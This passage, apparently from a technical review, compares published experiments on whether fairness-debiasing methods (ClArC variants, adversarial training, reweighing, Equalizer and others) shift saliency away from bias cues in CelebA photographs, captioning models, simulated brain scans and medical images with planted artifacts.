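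These figures should be reported separately for the four subgroups of tie and smile, since a tie can have opposite effects in different subgroups. They should also come from several seeds, each with a new vanilla model and new debiased versions made from it. Five seeds give five independent differences, and their average and spread are more informative about the debiasing method than RDDT is.

The same figures are useful for a control model that gets the extra training without the debiasing term. Charts in the workshop version of the necktie study include a method labelled "FINETUNE", which the text doesn't describe. If it is ordinary fine-tuning on the debiasing photographs, it is the missing control, and comparing the debiased models with it gives a better estimate of the effect of debiasing than comparing them with the vanilla model.

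At least two saliency methods should agree, preferably ones with different weaknesses. LRP and Integrated Gradients, which the necktie study used, are a reasonable pair because only LRP can give different maps for networks that compute the same function. If the ties are black, Integrated Gradients needs a baseline of another color. Grad-CAM adds a coarser check, but if ties lower the smiling score, it needs the map for "not smiling" or a version without the final ReLU. If the methods disagree, a paper should report each result with its settings instead of averaging them, because a black baseline or discarded negative values may fully explain the disagreement.

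## Measured shifts in photographs of people

Few published experiments measure how much debiasing shifts saliency in photographs of people. The necktie study is the most direct because it applies several methods to the same vanilla model and measures the same region each time.

### The necktie and hat experiment

Sztukiewicz and colleagues trained models to detect smiling in CelebA photographs, with wearing a necktie and wearing a hat as the two protected attributes. They set $\phi$, the correlation between the attribute and smiling, to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They trained the vanilla ResNet-50 in batches of 128 photographs with a learning rate of 0.0003, and used the one-pass training, separate debiasing set and balanced test set described earlier. The five debiasing methods were threshold adjustment, the adversarial methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Savani and colleagues, A-ClArC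 and RR-ClArC, all from the DetoxAI toolkit. Stępka and colleagues also list LEACE among the toolkit's methods for altering internal representations, but Sztukiewicz and colleagues did not include it.

The main charts show LRP maps for neckties. Sztukiewicz and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients and the hat experiment led to the same conclusions. This agreement is some reassurance, but the results aren't independent, because both kinds of map explain the same networks and the two attributes share a dataset, a task and an architecture.

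The results by method are as follows.

| Method | Average maps | Region metrics | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold adjustment | No substantial change | No change | Falls as $\phi$ grows |
| Savani and colleagues' method | Modest fall in the region | Good on most | Not discussed |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | Modest fall in the region | Very good | Rises as $\phi$ grows |
| A-ClArC | Fall in all four subgroups | High ADR and DIF | Lower |
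| RR-ClArC | Region almost empty, except in one subgroup | High ADR and DIF | Lower |

The study's results appear in charts without a table of values, so readers can estimate only rough bounds from the axes. In the workshop version, the accuracy axis runs from 0.75 to 0.90 and the equalized-odds axis from 0 to 0.5. The axis for ADR, the average fall in the region's saliency, extends below zero, which suggests that at least one method raised average saliency in the region at some value of $\phi$. Sztukiewicz and colleagues write that the ClArC methods "often" passed RDDT, the significance test for a fall. The test gives one result per value of $\phi$, so "often" means they failed it at some values.

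Threshold adjustment can't change the maps, so its measured shift of zero is a useful check on the measurements. If the same network had produced a different map on a second run, the small differences measured for the other methods would have been suspect.

The average maps show more detail than the charts, but they come from a single batch of 128 photographs split into four subgroups, or about 32 each if the batch was balanced. As noted earlier, the vanilla maps treat a necktie as evidence against smiling. This is odd if $\phi$ was positive, so perhaps the researchers planted a negative correlation and reported only its magnitude.

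RR-ClArC, the method with the most striking maps, removed nearly all relevance from the region except among unsmiling people with ties, the subgroup where the tie stood out most in the vanilla model's maps. The rescaling described earlier could partly explain this exception if RR-ClArC also weakened the strongest pixel elsewhere in the map.

Sztukiewicz and colleagues describe the adversarial methods' effect on the saliency maps as "modest", with the overall pattern largely preserved, but they find that Zhang and colleagues' method scores "remarkably well" on the metrics. Both descriptions can be correct, because a small but uniform fall in saliency would score very well on both DIF and RDDT. The evidence therefore points to a consistent fall in saliency for the adversarial methods, but not a large one.

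The cause of the fall is harder to establish. The charts in the workshop version include two controls that the text doesn't use: the "FINETUNE" method mentioned earlier, and $\phi = 0$, where ties carry no information about smiles and so there is no planted bias to remove. If the debiased models lost as much saliency at $\phi = 0$ as at $\phi = 0.8$, the loss would look like a side effect of further training, but if it grew with $\phi$, the case for a debiasing effect would be much stronger. Anyone with the underlying values could make both comparisons without training another network.

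Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that "effective" debiasing methods decrease saliency in the region. The claim is hard to test because "effective" could mean two things. If it means narrowing the equalized-odds gap, threshold adjustment is a counterexample, since it is designed to narrow that gap and can't change the saliency map. If it also requires a change in the network's reasoning, the conclusion is close to true by definition. The results support the narrower claim that four methods that alter the network's computation generally lowered saliency in a rectangle around the necktie. They don't show that any of the four made the network less dependent on gender, since the region and the fairness measure both concern ties.

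### Collars and hair colour

Unlike the necktie study, the hair-colour experiment by Dreyer and colleagues includes printed values and a vanilla model with the same amount of extra training. Their networks classified hair as blond or not blond in 33,480 CelebA photographs. These were a tenth of the dataset plus every remaining photograph of someone in a necktie, so collars were common. Collars rarely appear with blond hair in CelebA, largely because the dataset contains many dark-haired men in suits.

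After 40 passes of ordinary training and the ten further passes described earlier, the researchers measured the share of absolute LRP relevance that fell on the collar. They also measured accuracy on an ordinary test set and on photographs that show a collar. All figures are percentages.

| Method | VGG-16: relevance on collar | VGG-16: accuracy, ordinary / collar | ResNet-18: relevance on collar | ResNet-18: accuracy, ordinary / collar |
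|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 13.6 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 19.2 | 96.8 / 58.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 2.0 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 7.7 | 95.5 / 74.7 |
| P-ClArC | 4.3 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 7.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 |
| A-ClArC | 9.5 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 17.0 | 96.1 / 62.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 2.3 | 93.6 / 92.6 | 9.1 | 95.8 / 75.3 |

Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty, with the collar as its mask, cut the collar's share by 85% in VGG-16 and 60% in ResNet-18. RR-ClArC cut it by 83% and 53%, respectively. The extra training can't explain these reductions, because the vanilla models had the same further training. The reductions are also far larger than the standard errors of 0.4 to 1.9 points.

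A-ClArC had a much smaller effect. In ResNet-18 the share fell from 19.2% to 17.0%, a difference of about one standard error. This fits the earlier argument about A-ClArC's weakness and suggests caution about the necktie study, where A-ClArC appeared to reduce saliency in every subgroup. The two results don't contradict each other, because the architecture, region and task all differed, but A-ClArC's effect evidently isn't dependable.

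The loss of accuracy also varied. RR-ClArC barely lowered VGG-16's accuracy on the ordinary test set, but it lowered that of a third network, EfficientNet-B0, from 96.6% to 92.0%. A low share of relevance isn't enough on its own. In VGG-16, P-ClArC reduced the collar's share by two-thirds but also lowered accuracy, as mentioned earlier.

Dreyer and colleagues also measured sensitivity along the collar's concept direction, meaning the average size of the output's gradient along it. Each correction did best on the quantity closest to the one it trains on:

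| Method | VGG-16: sensitivity | ResNet-18: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.92 | 1.92 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.88 | 1.86 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The input-gradient penalty removed most of the relevance from the collar's pixels but left sensitivity along the collar direction nearly unchanged. RR-ClArC reduced that sensitivity by 98% in ResNet-18, yet almost half of the relevance stayed on the collar. Information about collars may still reach the output through directions that RR-ClArC doesn't penalize, or LRP may give some relevance to the skin and hair next to the collar. Which of the two methods ranks higher depends on the measure.

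In this experiment, some methods moved a large share of saliency off a piece of clothing associated with men. The experiment did not measure fairness across genders, so it does not show that these methods reduce gender bias.

### Changing the correlation in the training data

Researchers can also intervene before training by changing how strongly the protected attribute correlates with the label. Serianni and colleagues did this by rebalancing the data for two CelebA hair labels. With the original data, the overlap between the hair map and the "Male" map was 0.72 for blond hair and 0.65 for wavy hair, although the two labels had similar correlations with "Male".

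For each hair label, they built training sets in which the correlation with "Male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. An optimisation routine chose the sizes of the four subgroups, staying as close as possible to the original sizes. They then used Kendall's $\tau$ to test whether the overlap rose and fell with the correlation. This statistic compares every pair of settings:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

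where $C$ is the number of pairs in which the setting with the stronger correlation also has the greater overlap, and $D$ is the number in which it has the smaller one. Nine settings make 36 pairs, for example, and if 32 agree and 4 disagree, $\tau$ is $28/36$, or 0.778.

For wavy hair, $\tau$ was about 0.78, so weakening the correlation consistently reduced the overlap. For blond hair, it was close to zero. The paper's text gives 0.785 for wavy hair and 0.007 for blond hair, while its chart gives 0.778 and 0.073, but the difference doesn't affect the interpretation.

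Serianni and colleagues attribute the blond-hair result to the unlabelled feature mentioned earlier. That feature could plausibly be hair length, which other researchers had already identified as a hidden bias in CelebA. If this explanation is right, methods that rebalance blond hair against "Male" will work poorly, which matters because this pair of labels is a standard test for debiasing methods.

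They don't rule out a simpler explanation. Their chart plots the overlap against correlations that run from about −0.25 to −0.40 for blond hair and from about −0.20 to −0.60 for wavy hair. These are presumably correlations between the networks' predictions, since the training correlations covered a different range. If so, rebalancing changed the predictions for blond hair much less than those for wavy hair, and the maps for blond hair should change less too. Blond hair is also easier to predict (0.96 against 0.80 on a normalised precision score), so a network may identify it in much the same way whatever the training mix.

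The wavy-hair result is limited evidence of a shift because $\tau$ measures how regularly the overlap changed, not how much. The plotted scores lie mostly between 0.60 and 0.70. The overlap can also fall if the "Male" map moves while the wavy-hair map stays in place.

### Captions, where the aim was more attention to the person

Older work measured saliency on people in order to increase it. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied models that caption photographs. Such a model may write "man" because it detects a snowboard, or "woman" because it detects a kitchen. The caption is meant to describe the person, so the person's appearance is legitimate evidence for a gendered word and the surroundings are not. A successful correction should therefore raise saliency on the person, whereas correcting a smile classifier should lower saliency on the necktie region.

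Their model, Equalizer, adds two terms to the usual training loss. For the appearance confusion loss, they fill in the person's outline with the picture's average colour to get an altered picture $I'$, and penalise

$$|\,p(\text{woman} \mid I') - p(\text{man} \mid I')\,|.$$

When the person is hidden, the model should assign equal probability to "man" and "woman". The confident loss applies to the unaltered picture. For a photograph of a woman, it penalises the ratio of $p(\text{man})$ to $p(\text{woman})$, which lowers the probability of "man" relative to "woman" without requiring a gendered word instead of "person".

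Burns and colleagues started every model from the same captioning network and gave each one 500,000 further training steps, including a baseline with the ordinary loss. The comparison therefore includes the control that the necktie study doesn't discuss. To measure saliency, they used the pointing game, which checks whether the strongest point of a map falls inside the person's outline. They made one set of maps with Grad-CAM and another by blanking out one square of the picture at a time and recording how much less likely the gendered word became. The test set had 500 photographs of women and 500 of men. These are the percentages of hits for photographs of men, with the rate of wrong gender words over the whole set:

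| Model | Hits, Grad-CAM | Hits, blanked squares | Wrong gender word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | 19.5 | 17.5 | |
| Baseline with extra training | 34.3 | 40.4 | 19.3 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 34.1 | 42.2 | 18.3 |
| Gender words weighted ten times | 36.4 | 45.5 | 16.3 |
| Confusion loss only | 36.8 | 46.7 | 13.9 |
| Confident loss only | 39.6 | 47.5 | 10.1 |
| Equalizer (both losses) | 45.2 | 51.1 | 8.1 |

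Equalizer raised the hit rate, the share of photographs in which the map's strongest point fell on the person, by about 11 points with both kinds of map. With 500 photographs, a hit rate near 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rise is well beyond sampling noise. The agreement between the two kinds of map strengthens the result, because one is made by blanking out squares of the picture and requires no gradient. The strongest point still missed the person in about half of the photographs.

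Rebalancing the training data to equal numbers of men and women again barely changed the hit rate or the errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that even when the totals are equal, gender can still be unbalanced among photographs that contain a particular object, such as an umbrella. Balancing every combination of gender and object isn't practical with a large vocabulary.

Testing the models on photographs with the person masked checks their use of context more directly. A model with no gender bias would write "man" and "woman" equally often for these images. Equalizer wrote male words 1.98 times as often as female ones, compared with 3.45 times for the version with only the confident loss, so it relied less on the surroundings but still used them.

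Errors fell partly because the model used gendered words less often. For photographs of women, the share of captions with the wrong gender fell from 34% to 13%, while the share with a neutral word rose from 20% to 30%. For photographs of men, the share with the correct gender fell from 75% to 59%. A neutral word may be right when a person's gender isn't visible, but the fall in errors overstates how much better the model became at using the person's appearance.

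*Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022) masked the gendered words in captions and measured how much the remaining words revealed about gender. By this measure, Equalizer amplified gender bias. Equalizer's losses act only on the choice between "man" and "woman", so they could well move saliency onto the person for that word while leaving stereotypes in the rest of the caption.

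Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, argue that the 2022 measure, known as LIC, can't separate two directions of bias, inferring gender from objects and inferring objects from gender. They tested their own directional measure by covering more and more of the person in photographs given to BLIP, a captioning model. Their measure of inferring gender from objects rose from 10.0 to 33.4, on a scale that ends at 100, while LIC fell from 11.3 to 0.1. A score they computed from BLIP's attribution maps also rose, from 66.8% to 74.8%. The rise in the attribution score was caused by covering the person, and the test involved no debiasing method.

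### Vision transformers

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional. Recent models often use vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and use units called attention heads to combine information between them. *FairNVT* tests a training-time method on a vision transformer, again using CelebA, with smiling as the trait to predict and gender as the protected attribute.

The method keeps a pre-trained transformer frozen and trains two sets of small add-on layers, one to produce features for smiling and the other for gender. The method adds random noise to the gender features, joins them to the smiling features, and passes the result to the final classifier. Further loss terms push the two sets of features apart and penalise any difference in the rate of "smiling" predictions between men and women. That difference fell from 16.4 points in the vanilla model to 9.1, and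 the difference in true positive rates fell from 6.9 to 0.7.

*FairNVT* describes a vanilla model that often relied on the background, hair or beard, but the only evidence is the example maps discussed earlier, with no test-set averages or region metric. Even those examples are hard to attribute to debiasing, because accuracy also rose from 89.6% to 93.1%, and a network that detects smiles better would probably give more weight to the mouth even without debiasing.

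The noise doesn't guarantee a change in the map either. If $e(x)$ is the vector of gender features and $z$ the noise, then

$$\frac{\partial\,(e(x) + z)}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial e(x)}{\partial x},$$

so the gender features respond to the pixels exactly as they did before. Saliency on gender cues falls only if the final classifier learns to give the noisy features less weight. The gender information also remains recoverable. A separate network that tried to guess gender from the joined features was right only 52.1% of the time, but its accuracy rose to 92.5% when it received an average over 50 draws of the noise.

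*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) measures a change inside a vision transformer, though in different units. CLIP matches pictures to text, and the study used it to classify people into 42 professions from the FACET benchmark. The study searched for attention heads that carry gender or age bias and disabled them. One head in the final layer accounted for most of the reduction in gender bias among the most stereotyped professions, and the corrected predictions moved towards the right occupation. Disabling the candidate heads for age had weaker and less consistent effects, which suggests that the model encodes age more diffusely.

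Disabling a head is an intervention on the model, so it is better evidence of dependence than a heatmap. But a head can draw on any patch of the picture, so knowing which head carries the bias doesn't show whether it responds to a face, a uniform or the background. To connect the result to image regions, one could compute saliency maps with the head on and off and compare them inside masks for the face, clothing and background.

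## Measured shifts when the source of bias is known

An experimenter who plants a bias, for example by stamping a date on a tenth of the pictures of diseased patients, knows exactly which pixels carry it. They can also train the same network on the same pictures without the stamp to get an unbiased version of the vanilla model. With CelebA photographs, nobody can be sure that a necktie is the only cue the classifier takes from the area around it, or how the classifier would have behaved without the bias.

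A twin is a better reference than a model trained on rebalanced photographs, because those photographs may still contain other correlations. The twin's training set differs from the biased network's only in the planted effect, so if both networks also start from the same weights, any difference in their saliency or error rates comes from that effect.

### Simulated brain scans

The experiment by Stanley and colleagues has both advantages. They made 2,002 three-dimensional brain scans by deforming a template of an average brain. Each scan has its own overall deformation, so it represents a different simulated person. In 1,000 of them, a further deformation in the left insular cortex represents a disease. The deformations follow patterns of variation in 50 real scans, so they stay within the normal range of human anatomy.

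Another local deformation, the bias effect, marked group membership. It was present in 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones, which gives a $\phi$ of about 0.4. In the "near" version of the data, the bias effect was in the left putamen, next to the disease region. In the "far" version, it was in the right postcentral gyrus, in the opposite hemisphere. The researchers trained the twins on a third version, which had no bias effect. All three versions contained the same simulated people with the same disease deformations. The researchers also matched the distributions of disease severity and overall brain shape between the groups, so that neither group was easier to diagnose.

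They trained a convolutional network five times on each version, with the same five sets of starting weights and with deterministic computation. They then subtracted the twin's gap from each model's gap:

$$\Delta TPR_{\text{relative}} = \Delta TPR - \Delta TPR_{\text{no bias}},$$

where $\Delta TPR$ is the true positive rate in the group with the bias effect minus the rate in the group without it. They did the same for false positives. The subtraction is useful because the test groups are small. Only about 70 diseased test scans lacked the bias effect, so a true positive rate of 85% in that group has a standard error of about 4 points. The twin classifies the same simulated people, so much of this error should cancel.

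Stanley and colleagues averaged SmoothGrad saliency maps over ten correctly classified scans from each group and class, then scored the intensity of saliency in the bias region relative to the whole map. The table below gives relative gaps in percentage points, with standard deviations across the five seeds. Its saliency scores come from the appendix to the study's 2023 preprint and are for diseased scans with the near bias effect.

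| Model | Near: TPR gap | Near: FPR gap | Near: saliency score | Far: TPR gap | Far: FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 22.1 ± 2.7 | 20.3 ± 2.8 | 75.7 | 17.4 ± 2.8 | 11.9 ± 6.2 |
| Reweighing | 0.4 ± 1.8 | −0.7 ± 1.5 | 42.7 | −0.8 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 2.1 |
| Unlearning | 12.2 ± 3.0 | 15.5 ± 4.9 | 55.0 | 4.6 ± 4.2 | 3.6 ± 3.0 |
| Group models | −2.3 ± 6.5 | −1.5 ± 6.5 | 39.3 | −3.1 ± 6.6 | −1.5 ± 1.6 |
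| Unbiased twin | 0 | 0 | 47.2 | 0 | 0 |

The twin's saliency score in the near region is 47.2, although its training data contained no bias effect there. The region borders the disease region, so some of this saliency is probably due to the disease. The untreated model scored 28.5 higher than the twin, and reweighing removed all of that difference.

Reweighing also closed the gaps almost completely. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 84.3%, close to the twin's 84.8%. The test scans had the same 70/30 split as the training scans, so the untreated model's extra accuracy came from the shortcut.

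Conditions were favourable for reweighing. Three in ten scans went against the correlation, so the network had plenty of exceptions to learn from. Training also stopped once the validation loss no longer improved, which made the network less likely to fit nearly every training example. Fitting nearly all of them would have weakened the effect of reweighing.

### Unlearning left part of the bias

Unlearning met its own criterion, cutting the network's ability to predict the bias group to chance in every version of the data. Yet in the near version, more than half of the gap in true positive rate and about three-quarters of the gap in false positive rate remained. The saliency score fell further, losing 73% of its excess over the twin's score. A reader who saw only the saliency scores would have thought that unlearning had removed most of the bias.

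Stanley and colleagues suggest that the features of the disease and of the bias effect were too similar for the network to separate. Unlearning closed much more of the gaps when the bias effect was far from the disease, which supports this explanation. Another possibility is that a newly trained group predictor would still have found the group information.

Unlearning cut the gap in true positive rate from 17.4 points to 4.6, but the saliency score for the far region rose from 7.9 to 10.4. (The preprint's appendix labels these scores "Near Bias", apparently by mistake.) This is an exception to the paper's summary that the saliency scores were in line with how well each method worked.

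The far region's score is also hard to interpret in the untreated models, where it was about a tenth of the near region's even though the gap in true positive rate was only about a fifth smaller. A saliency score can be useful for comparing two models in one region but a poor guide to how much each region matters.

The saliency scores are also rougher than the gaps because they come from averages of ten scans, and the study's significance tests cover only the gaps. Using only correctly classified scans may also exaggerate a fall in the scores. If the untreated model diagnoses a scan correctly only because of the bias effect, and the debiased model gets it wrong, that scan can contribute to the untreated model's average map but not to the debiased model's.

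### Group models kept the gap for another reason

The relative gaps make separate group models look as fair as reweighing. The absolute rates in the near version do not:

| Model | TPR with / without bias effect | FPR with / without bias effect | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 93.9 / 73.5 | 26.8 / 7.8 | 20.4 |
| Reweighing | 84.3 / 84.7 | 14.4 / 16.3 | 1.9 |
| Unlearning | 92.7 / 81.5 | 26.8 / 12.4 | 14.4 |
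| Group models | 92.7 / 72.1 | 24.1 / 6.9 | 20.6 |

The group models had the same equalized-odds gap as models without debiasing. Their relative gap is close to zero because it is measured against group models trained on the scans without a bias effect, which had a gap of 22.9 points in true positive rate.

The cause is class imbalance, the difference in base rates described earlier. About 70% of the scans in one group showed disease, compared with about 30% in the other, so the first group's model tended to predict "disease" and the second's "healthy". This happened whether or not the scans contained a bias effect, because the labels alone determined which model each scan went to.

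The saliency scores showed no excess weight on the bias region, as expected when the bias effect doesn't vary within a group. Training separate models changed the cause of the gap but not its size. Stanley and colleagues point out that with real data, where no twin exists, one might have blamed the remaining gap on another difference between the groups.

### Later use of the same scans

In *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026) used the same scan generator for a different task, training networks to outline the left caudate, a structure deep in the brain. Half of their 312 scans had an extra deformation there. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the predicted and true outlines coincide and 0 when they don't overlap.

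When the deformation was strong, a network trained only on undeformed scans scored 0.93 on undeformed scans and 0.75 on deformed ones. Training on equal numbers of both raised the score on deformed scans to 0.88 and left the other at 0.93. Danaee and colleagues then tested ways of choosing which scans an expert should label next. Favouring uncertain scans from the lower-scoring group cut their measure of disparity by 75% compared with a standard method that selects scans by uncertainty over the whole scan.

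They report no saliency results, so the experiment adds evidence about gaps between groups but not about shifts in which image regions the model relies on. The deformation here changes the structure that the network has to outline, whereas in the earlier study it provided a shortcut to the diagnosis.

### Artifacts inserted into medical images

In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde and colleagues planted cruder biases in real medical images. They put a timestamp on 10% of the diseased training images in HyperKvasir, a collection of 10,662 endoscopy images. In ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, they added a black circle like the view through a microscope to 20% of the melanoma images.

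They then inserted the artifact into every image of a test set, whatever its class. On this biased test set, a network that treats a timestamp as a sign of disease will call healthy patients diseased. They also measured the share of LRP relevance that fell on the artifact, using exact masks. The vanilla model had ordinary fine-tuning without a debiasing term, so it serves as the control that the necktie study doesn't describe. These are the results for ResNet-50:

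| Method | Timestamp: relevance | Timestamp: accuracy, biased / clean | Circle: relevance | Circle: accuracy, biased / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.51 | 0.62 / 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.28 / 0.87 |
| Input-gradient penalty (RRR) | 0.45 | 0.82 / 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.51 / 0.84 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.34 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.86 |
| P-ClArC | 0.18 | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.59 / 0.82 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.87 |

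Every corrected model had less relevance on the artifact than the vanilla model and was more accurate on the biased images, but the best method depended on the measure. For the timestamp, P-ClArC had the lowest relevance, while RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy with nearly twice as much relevance on the timestamp as P-ClArC. RR-ClArC's accuracy on the biased images was within a point of its accuracy on clean images, so the timestamp was probably changing few of its answers.

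The difference between accuracy and relevance is clearer with the circle. The input-gradient penalty raised accuracy on the biased images from 0.28 to 0.51 but hardly changed relevance. RR-ClArC and reactive P-ClArC had the same relevance, 0.42, but their accuracies differed by 16 points.

Part of the explanation is that removing an artifact's influence doesn't give the network other evidence to use. P-ClArC doesn't retrain the network, which may have relied on timestamps and learned too little about the disease itself. Pahde and colleagues explain P-ClArC's poor accuracy in another network, VGG-16, in the same way. RR-ClArC retrains the later layers, so they can learn to use other evidence. The timestamp's remaining relevance after RR-ClArC is harder to explain. The timestamp may still produce positive and negative contributions that largely cancel, which would give it relevance without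 much effect on the answer.

The best method also depended on the network. Pahde and colleagues report in their appendix that, in VGG-16, the input-gradient penalty cut the timestamp's relevance from 0.26 to 0.06 and raised accuracy on biased images from 0.67 to 0.96. P-ClArC reached almost the same relevance, 0.07, but its accuracy was only 0.88. The penalty worked nearly as well when exact masks were replaced with masks computed from a concept direction (relevance 0.07, accuracy 0.94 to 0.95), so it may also help when no exact mask exists.

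In a vision transformer, RR-ClArC reduced the output's sensitivity along the timestamp's concept direction, the quantity it was trained to minimize, from 0.45 to 0.00. But relevance on the timestamp stayed at 0.21, and accuracy on the biased images stayed at 0.42, presumably because the network received the timestamp signal through other directions. The unchanged relevance was therefore accurate, while the sensitivity score alone would have suggested complete success.

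Debiasing can also increase relevance on the biased region. Pahde and colleagues ran the same kind of test on electrocardiograms, adding static noise to the first second of one channel for half of the patients with an enlarged left ventricle. When all recordings had the noise, the network without debiasing wrongly reported the condition in 43% of patients who didn't have it. The input-gradient penalty lowered that rate to 32%, but relevance on the first second rose from 0.48 to 0.57. P-ClArC lowered the rate to 2% and the relevance to 0.28.

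These results give one value per setting, without a spread across seeds, so small differences, such as the two points of relevance for the input-gradient penalty and the circle, could be noise. A difference as large as the one between 0.18 and 0.34 is less likely to be noise, though only repeated training could confirm this.

### Earlier versions of these experiments

Similar mismatches appear in the older work that these experiments build on. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues inserted a short text into skin images of one class and fine-tuned only the last layers of three networks. In EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the text from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the saliency maps did not reflect this improvement, as relevance on the text rose slightly from 63.9% to 65.6%.

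VGG-16 had the opposite result. The input-gradient penalty cut relevance on the text from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy rose only from 19.1% to 32.4%. Pahde and colleagues concluded that the text's signal was too strong and that retraining the last layers was not enough for the network to learn another strategy. Across the two networks, a large fall in relevance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a large gain in accuracy.

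When Dreyer and colleagues introduced RR-ClArC, they also tested biases that aren't confined to one part of the image. One was a barely visible message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values. Their heatmaps suggested that RR-ClArC was the most reliable method for reducing attention to the planted biases. The later tables are better evidence about the method because they report both relevance and accuracy for the same inserted artifacts in newer networks.

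### Coloured digits

Sarridis and colleagues tested BAdd, which supplies the biased feature during training, on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Each digit appeared on its own assigned colour with probability $q$. In the test set, every digit appeared equally often on each of the ten colours, so a network that used only colour would be right about 10% of the time.

They tracked the first convolutional layer's average activation over the background during 30 passes through the data. It was lower with BAdd than in the vanilla network, though they show this only as curves, without values. They also made ten copies of each test digit that differed only in background colour, and measured the cosine similarity of the network's features between copies, which is 1 when the features point in the same direction.

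| $q$ | Vanilla: similarity | BAdd: similarity | Vanilla: accuracy | BAdd: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.889 | 0.985 | 90.8% | 98.1% |
| 0.995 | 0.854 | 0.985 | 79.5% | 97.3% |
| 0.997 | 0.811 | 0.980 | 62.5% | 96.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.416 | 0.973 | 11.8% | 91.7% |

The activation curves are the weakest part of this evidence. Activation in the first layer shows how strongly the filters respond to the background, but later layers could discard that response or amplify it. First-layer activation is also not a saliency measure, because it is calculated without using the model's output. The similarity test is stronger because only the colour changes between copies, so any difference in the features must come from the colour.

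At $q = 0.999$, only one training digit in a thousand had the wrong colour. The vanilla network's accuracy was close to what colour alone would give, and BAdd's was 80 points higher. The brain-scan experiment had far more exceptions to the correlation, so reweighing's success there doesn't show that it would work when the correlation is this strong.

### How far an artifact can stand for a protected attribute

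A timestamp, like a necktie, is a small, clearly outlined object that is irrelevant to the task and that an experimenter can add to a picture. The artifact experiments are therefore most directly relevant to studies that use clothing as a stand-in for gender.

Planted artifacts are usually more closely tied to the label than gender is. Pahde and colleagues put each artifact into a single class, so in the training data an inserted timestamp always meant disease, whereas men and women appear in every class. In *Reveal to Revise*, the VGG-16 network's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 19.1% when the researchers put the planted text into every test image, but only from 80.1% to 71.5% when they pasted in real band-aids, which in this dataset tend to appear beside benign lesions. Some of that smaller loss may have come from band-aids covering the lesion. A debiasing method's effect on a planted artifact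 may therefore differ from its effect on a natural one that is less closely tied to the label.

Gender also shows through many cues at once, while most planted biases have only one. Sarridis and colleagues made a harder version of the digit test by biasing the colour of the digit as well as the background. At $q = 0.99$, BAdd's accuracy fell from 98.1% with only the background biased to 69.5% with both biased, while the vanilla network's fell to 25.5%.

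Correcting several cues one after another can also shift a model's reliance from one cue to another. *Reveal to Revise* corrected a network for skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers, keeping the earlier penalties in place. Relevance on rulers fell from 24.2% to 8.5% over the three steps. Relevance on skin markers fell from 18.4% to 12.8% after two steps, but rose to 14.6% after the correction for rulers.

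The bias effect in the brain scans resembles a protected attribute more than a timestamp does, because it is a variation in anatomy and can lie next to the evidence for the disease. Unlearning performed worst when the two were next to each other. The evidence for smiling and gender would overlap even more, since the mouth carries information about both.

Stanley and colleagues nevertheless say their groups are hypothetical and aren't meant to reproduce any real population. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, makes the same point about the generator and adds that experts still have to choose the brain regions. In real groups, the features that cause bias are often complex, related to one another or unknown.

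When bias is planted, the experimenter also knows whether there is any to correct. Stanley and colleagues applied unlearning to the scans with no bias effect, using group labels that corresponded to nothing in the images. Average accuracy fell from 84.8% to 79.3%, and the false positive rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Debiasing a real classifier could do similar damage if the classifier doesn't use the attribute or if the attribute labels are inaccurate.

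## Testing whether lower saliency means lower reliance

In the inserted-artifact experiments, debiasing sometimes appeared to work by one measure, relevance or accuracy, but not by the other. The accuracy tests changed the image and checked the output, which is close to measuring reliance directly. A saliency map estimates reliance without changing the image, so the map can improve while the model's dependence remains. This can happen when the map barely depends on the model, when the same information is available elsewhere in the image, or when two features occupy the same region.

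### Maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map changes when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method's maps stay the same in these tests, they can't show what a network learned from its data.

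Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's layers were given random weights. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps did not change no matter how many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

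With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the ranking by signed value lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies a gradient by the input, so shapes in the image appear in the saliency map regardless of what the network has learned. A dark tie on a white shirt could keep its saliency for the same reason.

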